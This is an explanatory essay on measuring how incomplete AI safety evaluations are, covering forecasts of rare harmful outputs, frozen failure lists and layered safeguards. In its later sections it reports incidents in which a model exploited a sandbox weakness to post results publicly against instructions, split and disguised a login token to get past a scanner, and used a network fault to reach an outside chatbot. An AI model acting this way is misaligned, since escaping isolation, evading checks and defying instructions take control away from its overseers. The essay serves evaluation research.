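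To check the forecasts, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four models from 2024. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts could be far off. The dangerous errors are forecasts that are too low, which the method made 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

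Jones and colleagues also tested whether different instructions from a developer would make a model choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The average error was five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler model. But the test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

Measuring very small probabilities can require asking a model the same question thousands of times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer repetitions. It steers the model towards harmful answers so that they appear more often, then corrects the estimate for the steering.

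Forecasts of this kind could improve d a great deal, because testers would no longer miss a weakness just because it didn't show up on the first try. They don't improve p, because someone has to name a behaviour before its probability can be measured. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later prompts resemble the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. They checked forecasts at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They think the method could extend to billions of prompts, but that would be six orders of magnitude beyond a test of 1,000.

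### Freezing the list

Any evaluator can measure how much a list lacks by keeping an old copy and waiting.

1. Save the list, the descriptions of the tests and the date before testing begins.
2. Collect every failure that anyone finds afterwards, including those that users, outside researchers and monitoring systems report.
3. Have two people who didn't write the list give each failure one of the three verdicts used for intrusion steps.
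4. Divide the number outside the frozen list by the total, on both the strict and the lenient reading.

Suppose a company finds 40 failures in six months. Thirty have their own entry, seven have only a broader one and three have none. The strict rate is 10/40, or 25%, and the lenient rate is 3/40, or 7.5%. With so few failures, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 14 to 40% and 3 to 20%. Even so, these rates would be a better basis than a guess for p in the company's next claim.

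The company should count its own red team's findings separately from everyone else's. A team that works from the list will mostly find what is on it, so its findings make the list look more complete than it is.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that such a check would have recorded. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the company told the model to post its results from a public coding benchmark only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two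 pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program was running.

OpenAI says its existing tests had not captured such behaviour. It paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged those they missed low in severity.

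OpenAI chose both failures as examples of what its tests had missed, so calculating a miss rate would also require counting the anticipated failures from the same period. The successful replays don't show that the next list is complete, because they repeat situations OpenAI already knew about.

### Do capability evaluations need a full list?

An evaluator could object that this matters little for dangerous-capability evaluations. If every way of causing a certain harm requires the same skill, a model that lacks the skill can't help with any of them, listed or not. An open-ended task also doesn't depend on a list, because the model can use any method it finds.

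OpenAI defines its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", in an open-ended way, without mentioning any particular attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra met this definition.

The objection that a list of attack methods is incomplete is strongest when an evaluation finds a model too weak to be dangerous. A model that breaks into a well-protected system has shown that it can, however incomplete the list is, but a finding that a model is too weak holds only under stricter conditions.

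The skill has to be necessary. Finding software flaws is not necessary for every intrusion, since exploits were the way in for only 32% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations with a known entry route. Many other intruders used stolen passwords or deceived somebody. To show that every route requires a skill, an evaluator needs either a good list of routes or an argument that covers all possible ones. If 10% of routes avoid the skill, that 10% has the same effect on the estimate as p.

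Testers also have to bring out the model's full ability. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so SecureBio tested both the public configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra and a variant without biological safeguards. Even without refusals, a model may fail because it had too little time or poor tools. An attacker may have better tools or get the missing skill from a colleague or another model. The claim therefore holds only for an attacker with no more help than the testers gave the model.

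Finally, the claim has to be about ability. Once a model has a dangerous skill, the company needs to know whether its safeguards will stop people from using that skill and whether the model will misuse it unprompted. Tests of both depend on which situations the testers think of. OpenAI found without a list that Astra had reached the Critical level. That finding made tests of the company's safeguards more important, and those tests do need a list.

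### What OpenAI says about completeness

OpenAI claimed broader evaluation coverage in some documents from the second half of 2026 than in others. It was most direct in its July report on long-running models, where it wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses three categories of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A reader would look in its threat modelling sections for the attacks the company had in mind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on unintended communication between agents and on leaving a decoy alone during difficult hacking problems. Both closely match what went wrong in July. An outsider can save a card's table of contents the day it is published and use it as a rough frozen list.

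OpenAI sets a higher standard for safety cases, which it describes as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, it says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and feedback). Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so "comprehensive" describes a goal and not the present documents. It admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

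OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes several layers of protection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists four: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

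Layers can make up for an incomplete list if one layer stops an unforeseen behaviour that another misses. If each of four layers missed 10% of failures independently, only one failure in 10,000 would get past all of them. But a single cause can disable several layers at once. Ee and colleagues give the example of an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. The break-up and the fall defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and only the last prevented a detonation.

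OpenAI's layered safeguards worked better on 20 September 2026, when a research model used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Isolation failed, but according to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. It now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes most of the delay for this kind of failure, but can't help with behaviour the monitor doesn't recognise.
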